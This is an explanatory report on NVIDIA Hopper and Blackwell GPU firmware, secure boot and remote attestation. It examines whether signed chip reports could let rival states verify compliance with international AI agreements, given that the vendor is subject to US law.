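# NVIDIA's signed GPU firmware and attestation services as evidence of compliance with AI agreements

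## What would a state be trusting if it accepted a report from an NVIDIA chip?

NVIDIA designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train and run many of the largest AI systems. Starting with the Hopper generation, whose main product is the H100, its chips can produce an attestation report, a signed electronic record that lists fingerprints of the low-level software and settings with which the chip started. Customers who rent computers use these reports to check that a machine is in a proper state before they send it private data. Researchers who work on arms control for AI are interested because, if the reports could also show how a data centre uses its chips, governments might rely on them to check whether other governments are keeping an agreement on AI. The problem is that NVIDIA signs the software and answers to the United States government.

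### Why check an AI agreement through chips?

Most of these agreements are still proposals. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, though neither government has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter agreement, in which the United States and China would lead a group of states in capping the size of AI training runs. Verification is central to their plan because the parties do not trust each other.

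In arms control, that checking is called verification. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares a world without it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat although both would prefer mutual restraint. The 1963 nuclear test-ban treaty left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required intrusive checking, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. New ways of verifying missiles later helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

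Chips are easier to inspect than trained models, data or code, which are files that anyone can copy and hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computing power practical to regulate: large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so others can detect them; governments can deny access to advanced chips; and the number of arithmetic operations gives a rough measure of what a system might be able to do. The supply chain is also very narrow. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. The paper cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China.

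Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are being used for, because a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. Inspectors could infer the use from outside the chip, with power meters, cameras or devices on the network cables, or they could use features inside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists on-chip features as one of six possible layers of verification. It says they offer the most direct view of what a chip computes, but warns of severe security problems. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven call for on-site inspectors and four for on-chip verification mechanisms.

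Despite the warnings, the on-chip route has the advantage that some of its components are already on the market. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, are the least mature. But attestation and the protections around it are ordinary commercial products. In a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute has already used features of this kind to run safety tests on a model without exposing confidential material.

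### From firmware to attestation

Firmware is low-level software that runs on small processors inside the chip, separate from the circuits that do the AI arithmetic. It starts the chip and controls what the rest of it may do for as long as the chip is running. People who design verification schemes care about this control because firmware could, for example, make a chip keep a log or stop it from running certain jobs. NVIDIA's firmware is mostly closed, so a GPU's owner has the binary code but no readable source.

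A hash is a short number, calculated from a file of any length, that can identify a piece of firmware without anyone reading it. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different number, and with a good hash function nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same number. When a chip hashes its own firmware or settings, the result is called a measurement. A matching measurement shows that the chip loaded the same code that is on someone's list, but not what that code does.

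The signer of a file holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a digital signature for that file, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that someone with the private key signed exactly that file. The check doesn't show who used the private key or why, so a signature made by a thief with a stolen key, or by an engineer under a court order, also passes.

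Someone who receives a signed report from a remote chip needs to know whose public key verifies the signature. A certificate is a short signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. Whoever signed the certificate needs one too, and so on, forming a certificate chain that ends in a root certificate. This only partly solves the problem, because nobody else has signed the root and the reader must decide whether to accept it. For an NVIDIA GPU, the chain ends at the manufacturer, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains.

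Signatures also control which firmware the chip will run. In secure boot, each piece of code checks the signature of the next before handing over to it, and the chip will not start firmware that fails the check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traced this process on the H100, where NVIDIA signs the firmware and a security processor inside the GPU validates the signatures. Baker and colleagues observe that the hardware vendor normally approves the software in such schemes. The first link in this chain of checks is called the root of trust. Nothing else in the system tests it, so everyone must assume that this part of the chip is correct.

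Attestation lets someone check a chip's firmware and settings remotely. The chip measures both as it starts and writes the measurements into a report. It signs the report with a key derived from a secret number, unique to that chip, which was burned into the silicon at the factory. The recipient checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the root, and compares the measurements with a list of correct ones. The report is trustworthy only if the chip's secret number stays secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that if chips reported their own location, anyone who extracted the private key could fake the location. The same is true of any other report signed this way.

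NVIDIA offers attestation as part of confidential computing, a mode that shields code and data from whoever runs the machine. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the main processor encrypts so that the host can't read it. The virtual machine exchanges data with the GPU over an encrypted link. This lets a bank, for example, process its data on a cloud company's hardware without the company seeing it.

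In that arrangement, the cloud company is the untrusted party. Gu and colleagues describe a design that is meant to stay secure even if the people running the machine control its operating system, load different firmware onto the GPU or physically pull it out of its slot. The chip and its maker are trusted. Academic work on attestation usually starts from the same assumption. For example, *PAL\*M*, a scheme for proving properties of AI models, assumes that the H100 hardware is trustworthy. This is sensible for the bank, because NVIDIA has no conflict with it and would lose a great deal of business by deceiving it.

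### Host, verifier and vendor

A report from an NVIDIA chip involves three parties. The host owns or physically holds the chips, the verifier reads the report and decides whether to believe it, and the vendor, NVIDIA, designed the chip and signs its firmware. Most writing on AI agreements uses only two roles, a Prover who tries to demonstrate compliance and a Verifier who examines the evidence. Two roles are enough when the evidence comes from an inspector's notes, but with a signed chip report, much of what the verifier has to believe is about the vendor.

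A state that accepted the report would be trusting that the silicon matches its description and contains no hidden functions. It would also be trusting that NVIDIA uses its signing keys only for firmware it has told the public about, that no one has copied those keys, and that the closed code behind each approved fingerprint behaves as NVIDIA describes. Each of these assumptions could be false even if the host were honest.

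NVIDIA cannot pass for a neutral third party between the United States and China, because the US government has legal power over it, though it might in a commercial dispute between two companies. The US Bureau of Industry and Security used that power openly when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023. An export rule is very different from a secret order to sign false firmware, and it does not prove that such an order would be lawful or that NVIDIA would obey it. But a rival state would have to allow for the possibility. Baker and colleagues list the verifier's distrust of chip designers and manufacturers among the inherent difficulties of on-chip verification, and single out a US–China agreement as the case where this problem is most serious.

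### Two cases

The conflict of interest takes a different form depending on whose chips are under scrutiny.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Host | A data centre in the United States | The rival state, or a company there |
| Verifier | The rival state | The United States |
| Vendor | NVIDIA, under US law | NVIDIA, under US law |
| What the rival state fears | A false "compliant" | Spying, shutdown or a false accusation |

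In case 1, American companies run NVIDIA chips in American data centres, and a rival state, say China, receives the reports. China worries that a report will read "compliant" while the chips do something forbidden. The host and the vendor are both subject to the US government, whose promise is being checked. The commercial design protects the reader of a report against a host acting alone, but not against a host and vendor acting together, because the bank didn't need that protection.

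In case 2, the chips are in the rival state and the United States reads the reports. The vendor is on the verifier's side, and the host is the suspect, as in the cloud. The United States would worry about whether the chip's security could withstand attack. Gu and colleagues note that the design does not account for sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the wiring inside, and Scher and Thiergart caution that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. The rival state would worry about running closed firmware in its own data centres that only a company under a foreign government's authority can change. That firmware might leak secrets, switch off the chips, or report a violation that never happened.

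For now, case 2 would cover a fairly small stock of hardware, about one frontier chip in eighteen even if every chip that Epoch AI attributes to China came from NVIDIA. Legal sales were not expanding that stock quickly in September 2026. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that chips with an American export licence were still not moving to China. A treaty between equals would probably involve both cases at once, with each state proving its own compliance while checking the other's. The cases still need separate treatment because a remedy for one can be useless in the other. For example, a guarantee that the firmware cannot spy would reassure a Chinese host but would not help a Chinese verifier.

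### When a report counts as evidence

A report is credible when a cheating host would be much less likely to produce it than a host that was keeping the agreement. Suppose an American data centre sends a hundred reports, all reading "compliant". If a cheating host could have produced the same hundred reports, the verifier has learned nothing from them, however sound the signatures. Baker and colleagues mention 90 per cent confidence as a level that a verifier might find sufficient. A state that already suspects its rival will need stronger evidence to reach that level than a state that does not.

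The definition depends on what would happen if someone cheated, so NVIDIA's everyday reputation, even if deserved, is a weaker argument than it looks. The rival state in case 1 has to ask what the reports would look like if the United States were in breach. If an American company hid a training run from its own government, it would get no help from that government and perhaps none from NVIDIA. A false report would then be hard to produce, and a clean report would keep a good part of its value. If the government itself ordered the training run, the party with the motive to fake the report would also have power over NVIDIA. A clean report would then be weak evidence of compliance unless NVIDIA were technically unable to fake one or outsiders could detect the fake.

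The same report can therefore be credible to one reader and worthless to another. Washington could reasonably believe a report from a chip in Shanghai, while Beijing would have no reason to believe the same report from a chip in Texas. The test is reversed for accusations, so a report of a violation is credible only if it would be much less likely had the host kept the agreement. In case 2, the United States would presumably want other countries to act on the accusation, so they too would have to judge evidence from a chip in China running firmware signed by an American company.

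## What firmware runs inside an NVIDIA GPU, and who can change it?

Three of the small processors inside a Hopper or Blackwell GPU matter most for attestation: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2). NVIDIA has published little about the firmware that runs on them. A developer who asked about SEC2 on NVIDIA's forum, in the thread *About CE and SEC2*, was told that the name was internal and that NVIDIA did not document the part further. Gu and colleagues give the fullest public account. They recorded the traffic between the chip and its driver, the software on the main processor that operates the GPU, and compared it with NVIDIA's patents.

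### The three processors

The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, and it controls whether the other firmware may run. Its first instructions are in a boot ROM, memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, describes the FSP as the GPU's internal root of trust. The FSP also lets outside software access configuration switches, or "knobs". One turns confidential computing on or off, and another controls the links to neighbouring GPUs. Changing a knob doesn't require new firmware, and a stored change applies from the next start.

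The GSP manages the chip once it is running. Its main program, the GSP Resource Manager (GSP-RM), sets up the hardware and allocates its resources in response to requests from the driver. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command in that traffic. In confidential computing, the GSP also agrees on a master secret with the driver inside the confidential virtual machine, and the two sides derive 44 encryption keys from it. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic with SEC2, and the other 32 belong to the copy engines, the hardware units that move data in and out of the GPU's memory.

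SEC2 handles data and commands entering the chip. It can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it. In confidential mode, it decrypts what the virtual machine sends and puts the result in the Compute Protected Region, a part of GPU memory that the host cannot read. It can also wipe that memory after a program finishes with it. NVIDIA's patents also describe SEC2 setting up the protected region and producing the attestation report.

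Firmware on these processors therefore has considerable control over memory and keys. The GSP encrypts data leaving the protected region and decrypts data entering it, so its code can read data the host can't. The GSP also holds the master secret, so a flaw or hidden function in its code could expose all the traffic. Public sources are less clear about scheduling. SEC2 can check a keyed checksum on commands before they execute, so its code could block work. But Gu and colleagues do not trace how much the GSP's resource management determines which job runs next.

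Firmware on the chip runs at different privilege levels. *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, another page of the kernel documentation, describes three levels on Ampere (the generation before Hopper) and earlier designs. Code at the highest level has "access to pretty much everything on the chip", and the hardware checks its signature. Code at the lower levels has fewer rights and needs a more privileged program to load it. On Ampere, the GSP-RM runs at the middle level. According to the page, most of this should hold for later designs, though details may change.

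### How an H100 starts

On Hopper, secure boot runs through the processors in a fixed order. An NVIDIA engineer outlined the process in answers on a forum thread about SEC2 and the chip's root of trust, and Gu and colleagues worked out most of the remaining detail by watching the driver.

1. Some boards carry an external root-of-trust chip, a controller made by the company Microchip. It starts before the GPU's own processors. It controls the board's flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, and it authenticates the FSP's firmware and loads it from there.
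2. The FSP's boot ROM authenticates the same firmware a second time, and the FSP begins to run it.
3. The driver waits until the FSP has finished, then places two files in the computer's ordinary memory. One is the GSP First Mutable Code (GSP-FMC), a loader. The other is the GSP-RM.
4. The driver sends the FSP a message with the location of the GSP-FMC, its hash, a public key and a signature.
5. The FSP copies the GSP-FMC, verifies the signature and lets the loader run.
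6. The GSP-FMC reserves a region of GPU memory, copies the GSP-RM into it, checks that copy and starts it on the GSP.

In the last two steps, the chip copies the file before checking it. This order matters because the host can write to the computer's ordinary memory. If the chip checked the file there and copied it afterwards, the host could swap the file in between.

The message in step 4 contains both the signature and the public key. An attacker could sign a file with their own private key and send the matching public key, so the chip must compare the key it receives with some record of NVIDIA's key. That record is presumably fixed in the silicon, but the kernel documentation does not describe the comparison.

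The driver thus delivers the GSP's firmware but cannot alter it. The NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that hardware prevents any change to the firmware between loading and the next reset.

### Blackwell, and the disagreements about who does what

SEC2 played a much larger role in starting earlier chips. On Ampere, SEC2's boot ROM checked a program called the Booter, which then checked the GSP-RM and started it. On Hopper, the FSP took over this work. The public evidence about Blackwell is conflicting.

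Gu and colleagues read NVIDIA's driver code and concluded that, from Blackwell on, SEC2 can also start the GSP, by a process similar to the FSP's. But in a source code comment in nova-core, a newer open-source driver for Linux, NVIDIA (2026) groups Hopper with Blackwell and says that neither uses SEC2 when starting. A patch to the same driver by Hubbard (2026) gives the FSP's start-up message one version number for Hopper and another for Blackwell, so at least some Blackwell chips start through the FSP.

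Both accounts may be right about different chips. In the forum thread *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, the owner of a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with a Blackwell GPU, posted the machine's error log. The log shows that the driver tried to prepare SEC2's start-up commands, but SEC2 did not respond in time, and the driver could then not start the GSP firmware. So at least one Blackwell product uses the SEC2 route. The log doesn't show how the large data-centre chips start, and those chips matter far more for an AI agreement.

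Accounts also differ on which processor produces the attestation report. According to Gu and colleagues, speakers at NVIDIA's 2023 developer conference said it was the FSP, while the company's patents assign the job to SEC2. In the forum thread on the root of trust, NVIDIA's engineer said that a section of the GSP's firmware signs the report. Gu and colleagues' own description seems inconsistent, since they write that only SEC2 can read the chip's secret identity key but that the certificate for that key corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM.

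Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved functions between the FSP and SEC2 as the design evolved. They think it doesn't matter for security which processor performs a function, because the user has to trust both anyway. But a rival state that wanted to audit the code behind the reports would need to know which program to ask for, and NVIDIA's public statements name three candidates.

### How NVIDIA came to require signatures

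NVIDIA began to require signed firmware almost a decade before it sold confidential computing on GPUs. The best public record of the change comes from Nouveau, a free Linux driver for NVIDIA cards. Outside programmers began building it in 2007 through reverse engineering, working out how the hardware behaves without the manufacturer's documentation.

In September 2014, NVIDIA engineer Ritger warned in *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* that some functions of NVIDIA's Maxwell generation of chips would be available only to firmware the company had signed (Ritger, 2014). He described the restricted set as "pretty small" but expected it to grow slowly with each generation. He also doubted that the decision would be popular.

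Signed firmware caused problems for Nouveau. The slide deck *nouveau*, by Airlie, a Red Hat engineer who worked on the driver, lists the effects. Start-up became complicated, and the project depended on special firmware from NVIDIA that diverged from the firmware the company's own driver used. When that firmware failed, "only NVIDIA can really debug" it. NVIDIA also did not supply the firmware that Nouveau needed to raise a card's clock speed. When the Pascal cards came out in 2016, Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source* reported that Nouveau would have to run them at their start-up speed, which was usually very low. Nouveau's developers had good reason to write their own replacement, but Phoronix expected that they might have to wait for NVIDIA's files.

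NVIDIA next moved much of the driver onto the GPU. The Turing generation of 2018 introduced the GSP, and NVIDIA split its driver into one part that runs on the main processor and another, the GSP-RM, that runs on the GPU. In driver version 470.94, only "a few select products" used the GSP by default, according to the manual's chapter on it, NVIDIA's *Chapter 41. GSP Firmware*. By version 575.64, every GPU that supported the firmware used it by default, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*.

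That move made it easier for NVIDIA to publish the source code of its kernel modules, the parts of the driver that run inside the core of the operating system, which it did in May 2022. According to Airlie, the company had moved its "secrets" to the GSP, so the remaining code no longer contained any. In its announcement, NVIDIA also credited the GSP, saying that the gradual shift to the new design had made the open code ready for use in data centres.

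### What is open and what is closed

In 2024 NVIDIA made the open modules the default for new installations, and Blackwell GPUs work only with them. According to NVIDIA's driver notes, confidential computing also requires them, even on Hopper GPUs, which can still run ordinary jobs with the older closed modules. NVIDIA has also published nvTrust, a set of tools that configure confidential mode and check attestation reports.

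A customer's program reaches the kernel modules through the user-mode driver of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs. NVIDIA distributes this driver only as binary code, and the driver is the same whichever kernel modules the owner installs.

| Code | Where it runs | Source code | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROMs | Inside the GPU | Closed | Nobody, once the chip exists |
| FSP firmware | FSP | Closed | NVIDIA |
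| GSP-FMC and GSP-RM | GSP | Closed | NVIDIA |
| SEC2 firmware | SEC2 | Closed | NVIDIA |
| CUDA user-mode driver | Main processor | Closed | NVIDIA releases new versions |
| Kernel modules | Main processor | Open | Anyone who rebuilds them |
| nvTrust tools | Main processor | Open | Anyone |

All the open code runs on the main processor. It shows outsiders which requests the driver sends to the firmware and in what format, and Gu and colleagues relied on it heavily. But it doesn't show what the firmware does with those requests. For example, a reader can find the line where the driver sends the GSP a request to move a block of memory, but can't tell from the open code whether the GSP keeps a copy.

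The closed part is also large. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reported that NVIDIA added 62MB of GSP files to the public collection of firmware for Linux. NVIDIA put them there because Nouveau, the free driver, can also load the GSP-RM. A user can therefore replace NVIDIA's whole driver on the main processor with free software and still have NVIDIA's closed program managing the GPU.

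### Updates and returning to older versions

NVIDIA distributes new firmware by two routes. The first is the driver, which comes with the GSP's firmware. Installing a new driver puts the matching firmware files on the computer's disk, and the driver sends them to the chip when it starts the GSP. An owner who updates the driver to fix a bug or use a new feature therefore usually changes the GSP's firmware too, perhaps without noticing.

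Other firmware stays in memory chips on the board, and the owner has to overwrite it in a separate operation called flashing. Owners of the DGX H100 and H200, NVIDIA's own eight-GPU servers, download firmware packages from the company's support portal. The release notes for one package, *Version 25.12.2*, list separate files for the motherboard and the tray that holds the GPUs. On boards with the external root-of-trust chip, that chip also oversees changes to the flash memory.

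In both cases NVIDIA supplies the firmware and the owner decides when to install it. These documents describe no way for NVIDIA to install new firmware on a GPU against its owner's wishes. A Chinese data centre could in principle disconnect its machines from the internet and keep its existing firmware. The owner's other freedoms are modest: changing the settings that the FSP exposes, rebuilding the kernel modules, or choosing among the firmware versions that NVIDIA has signed.

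Manufacturers limit even that last choice with rollback protection, which makes a device reject firmware older than a certain version. Signatures don't expire, so a chip that checked only the signature would accept every version NVIDIA had ever signed for it. An attacker could then reinstall an old version and exploit a security hole that NVIDIA has since repaired.

NVIDIA has set at least one such limit. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that NVIDIA does not support downgrading Hopper server boards from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. This could mean that the hardware refuses the older versions, or only that NVIDIA won't help if something goes wrong. If the hardware refuses them, a host cannot bring back an old vulnerability after the update. Otherwise, a verifier has to check the firmware version in every attestation report.

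Rollback limits protect the cloud customer, but they complicate inspection of the firmware by a state. Suppose Chinese engineers spent a year studying version 1.7.1 and found nothing wrong. Once a data centre had moved to 1.8.0, it might be unable to return to 1.7.1, and the engineers would have to start again on the new version.

Refusing the update would preserve their work, but the data centre would miss later security fixes. If it also froze the GSP's firmware, it would have to freeze the rest of the driver, because NVIDIA requires the kernel modules, firmware and user-mode driver to come from the same release. An agreement could name one approved version and let both states study it for as long as they liked. But if someone found a serious flaw in that version, only NVIDIA could sign the fix, and the chips would have to run either firmware with a known flaw or firmware that the rival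 state had not yet examined.

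## How does a Hopper or Blackwell GPU prove what it is running?

If two states approved one firmware version, each would need to know whether chips in the other country had loaded it. Secure boot cannot show this, because the chip also accepts other versions that NVIDIA has signed. The verifier therefore needs an attestation report. Gu and colleagues worked out most of the details of attestation on an H100 by intercepting the functions in nvTrust and the driver that handle reports and certificates.

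### The keys and the certificate chain

The secret each GPU receives at the factory includes a private key called the device identity key. The key is stored in fuses, tiny circuit elements that change permanently when programmed, so nobody can replace it later. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host.

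The device identity key does not sign reports. For that, the GPU makes a separate attestation key as it starts, by mixing a fused secret with measurements of some of its firmware:

$$k_{\text{att}} = f(s, m)$$

Here $s$ is the secret, $m$ are the measurements, and $f$ is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. A chip gets the same key whenever it starts with the same firmware, and an unrelated key if the firmware version changes. If an attacker extracts the attestation key from a GPU with flawed firmware, the owner can limit the damage by installing the repaired version. The GPU then has a new attestation key, and the stolen one cannot sign reports for the new firmware.

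The attestation key is new to the verifier, so the GPU uses its device identity key to sign a certificate for it. NVIDIA has already signed a certificate for the device identity key. Gu and colleagues found five certificates in the whole chain.

| Certificate | Whose key signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU's device identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | NVIDIA's provisioner key | The GPU |
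| Provisioner | NVIDIA's model key | The driver |
| Model | NVIDIA's root key | The driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's root key | The verifier's own copy |

"Model" here presumably means a chip design, not an AI model. The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it and uses a copy it already has. Otherwise, a host who had tampered with the driver could supply a false root and a complete false chain beneath it. A state would therefore have to obtain NVIDIA's root certificate beforehand, by a route the host does not control.

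The verifier also uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. Revocation matters because the chip's own certificates may be valid indefinitely. Intel (2026) published a sample result for Blackwell GPUs in which the expiry date is 31 December 9999.

### What the report contains

Before requesting a report, the verifier chooses a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. In NVIDIA's format the nonce is 32 bytes long and has $2^{256}$ possible values, so the verifier will practically never choose the same one twice. The GPU puts the nonce in the report, then signs the whole report.

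Without the nonce, a host could reuse an old report. It could start the GPU in an approved state on Monday, save the signed report, restart the GPU with different settings on Tuesday, and send the verifier Monday's report, which would still have a valid signature. The nonce lets the verifier detect this, because Monday's report can't contain a number that the verifier chose on Tuesday.

The main part of the report is a set of 64 numbered records. Each contains a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings, along with the entry's size and a code for the measurement type. A separate block gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the start-up firmware stored on the GPU's board).

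The verifier uses these two version numbers to look up two files of reference values, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, which NVIDIA signs and publishes online. Each file has its own certificate chain, which the verifier also checks. The files may list several acceptable values for some records. The verifier also confirms that no record has values in both files, because it would then be unclear which file applies.

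### The acceptance rule

The verifier accepts a report if it passes four tests:

$$\text{Accept} \iff C \land S \land (n' = n) \land (m_i \in A_i \text{ for every record } i)$$

$C$ means the certificate chain is valid, and $S$ means the signature on the report is valid. The verifier sent the nonce $n$, and the report contains the nonce $n'$. The hash in record $i$ is $m_i$, and $A_i$ is the set of values that NVIDIA's files allow for that record. The symbol $\land$ means "and", so a report must pass every test.

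NVIDIA's software divides the rule into much smaller steps. The current version of *GPU Claims*, the list of results that its checking tools produce, has 31 entries for each GPU. Several belong to $C$. One records whether the firmware identifier in the attestation certificate matches the one in the report. A match ties the attestation key to the firmware that helped to create it. Others record whether the verifier could fetch the reference files, whether their signatures are valid, and whether they are for the right versions.

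Two further entries record the state of secure boot and of the GPU's debugging functions. A treaty verifier could add its own conditions to the rule, such as rejecting any GPU that has debugging switched on or runs a firmware version other than the one both states had studied. An agreement on a single version would need the second condition, because NVIDIA's files only show that the values are correct for whichever version the GPU is running.

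### One report that passes and one that fails

Suppose a Chinese verifier checks two GPUs in a Texas data centre. Both send reports with valid certificates, valid signatures and the correct nonces, and the reports list the same driver and VBIOS versions. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Allowed values | GPU A | GPU B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3f9a | 3f9a | 3f9a |
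| 2 | 81c0 or d25e | d25e | 07bd |
| 3 to 64 | As in NVIDIA's files | All match | All match |

GPU A passes, so if the chip's secrets are safe and NVIDIA has been honest in its files, the verifier now knows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU produced this report after receiving the nonce, and that it started with firmware and settings on NVIDIA's list. NVIDIA similarly says the purpose of attestation is to prove that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. None of the 64 records describes the customer's program or any model the GPU may be training.

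GPU B fails because of record 2. The report's valid signature still shows that it came from a genuine GPU, and the mismatch shows that whatever record 2 measures was not in an approved state. The verifier cannot tell from the hash how large the difference is.

If secure boot worked, GPU B cannot be running firmware that someone other than NVIDIA wrote, so the mismatch more likely comes from an unusual setting or from firmware that NVIDIA signed but left off the list for that version. If an attacker bypassed secure boot, the mismatch could also be a sign of tampering.

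Attestation can fail for innocent reasons. Confidential computing has a development mode, which keeps the encryption but lets engineers use the performance counters that the normal confidential mode disables. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), attestation fails on any GPU that starts in this mode. An engineer using it to diagnose a slow program would therefore get the same overall result as a host trying to conceal what it is running.

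GPU B's report would be weak evidence of a violation, since a complying host could easily have produced it. The verifier could reasonably treat the GPU as unproven, ask the host for an explanation, and request another report after a restart. It would also want to know which record failed, but the current version of NVIDIA's results gives only "success" or "fail" for the whole comparison, so the verifier would have to compare the records itself. An older version listed each mismatching record's number, with the reported and expected values.

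A GPU running in confidential mode may not have passed attestation. The driver blocks programs until someone sets the GPU's "ready" state, which NVIDIA describes as a record of whether the system has met the attestation requirements. But according to the 2025 release notes, users can also set it by hand. A host could therefore skip the check and start work, so a remote verifier needs the signed report even if the GPU is running programs.

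### Session keys between the GPU and the virtual machine

The encrypted link between the GPU and the confidential virtual machine needs a secret that both sides know, but the host can read everything they send each other. They solve the problem with a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain. In the textbook version of this method, everyone knows a large prime number $p$ and another number $g$. The GPU picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$, the remainder after dividing $g^a$ by $p$. The driver in the virtual machine picks a secret number $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

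$$(g^b)^a \equiv (g^a)^b \equiv g^{ab} \pmod p$$

The GPU and the driver now have the same number. The host has access only to the two messages and has no practical way to calculate the number from them. The GPU and the driver derive all their encryption keys from a secret they agree on in this way.

The key exchange does not by itself show who is at the other end. A host could impersonate the GPU to the virtual machine and the virtual machine to the GPU. It would then share a separate secret with each and could read every message it passed between them. This is one reason the GPU needs an identity that the virtual machine can check.

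Once the keys are in place, the two sides encrypt their traffic with AES-GCM, a standard method that also attaches a tag to each message. If the host changes a message in transit, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message. Each side also counts the messages, so the host can't record one and send it again. The system destroys the keys when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

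All this protects the customer's data from the host, but it does less for a treaty verifier. If an American AI company owns the data centre, it controls both the virtual machine and the GPU, and the encrypted link between them hides the company's work from outsiders, including the verifier. The link would help the verifier only if the virtual machine ran software that both states had agreed on, but the GPU's report contains no measurement of that software.

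### Why the CPU has to send a report too

The virtual machine runs on the CPU and holds a copy of the session keys. If the host could read the virtual machine's memory, it could take the keys and decrypt everything they protect, however secure the GPU was. Intel states that a GPU alone is not a complete protected environment for confidential computing. The GPU depends on a CPU that can isolate a virtual machine from its host, using either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). For AMD processors, NVIDIA recommends the newer version, SEV-SNP, which also protects the memory from tampering.

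These CPUs produce their own attestation reports, which include measurements of the virtual machine. Intel has a service that checks the CPU and GPU reports together.

1. Software on the host's side collects a report from the CPU and one from each GPU.
2. It sends them all to Intel's service.
3. Intel checks the CPU's report. It normally forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's service.
4. Intel combines the answers in one signed result, with separate sections for the CPU and the GPUs.

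One request can cover up to eight GPUs. The result includes details for each GPU and an overall "true" or "false" for the group. Checking a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would take at least 1,250 requests.

A dishonest host might combine a valid CPU report from one server with a valid GPU report from another, and Intel's design allows the GPU to be in a remote machine. The verifier therefore has to rely on the software in the virtual machine to request the report from the GPU it actually uses. The CPU's measurements can show whether that software is the expected version.

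The CPU's report and the GPU's report cover different parts of the system, so the CPU's report is not an independent check on the GPU. A flaw in either part can undermine the whole system. A rival state would have to trust Intel or AMD as well as NVIDIA, and all three are American companies.

### Which chips and modes NVIDIA supports

Published accounts disagree about whether confidential computing works with several GPUs at once, largely because they describe the technology at different dates. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but could give only one to a confidential virtual machine. Their GPUs had VBIOS version 96.00.61, and in August 2025 NVIDIA listed 96.00.D9 as the minimum for its multi-GPU mode on Hopper, so old firmware may explain the difference. NVIDIA's documents from that month conflict about Blackwell. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper described a mode with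 up to eight GPUs, while the release notes listed support for only one per virtual machine and described the limit as temporary.

NVIDIA has since removed that limit. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.0.0 of Confidential Containers, its 2026 package for running protected AI programs, list multi-GPU support for the H100, H200 and B200. The notes for version 1.1.0 add the B300.

Hopper's multi-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs of a server, and the four switches that link them, to one virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, which travels over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between them. NVIDIA left traffic between GPUs over NVLink, its fast connection, unencrypted to improve performance, and extended attestation to cover the switches as well as the GPUs. Blackwell's multi-GPU mode encrypts both kinds of traffic.

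| Chips | One GPU | Several GPUs | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Yes | Eight, with Protected PCIe | Not encrypted |
| H20, H800 | Yes, with recent enough firmware | Not listed | – |
| B200, B300 | Yes | Up to eight | Encrypted |
| RTX Pro 6000 (Blackwell) | Yes | Not listed | – |

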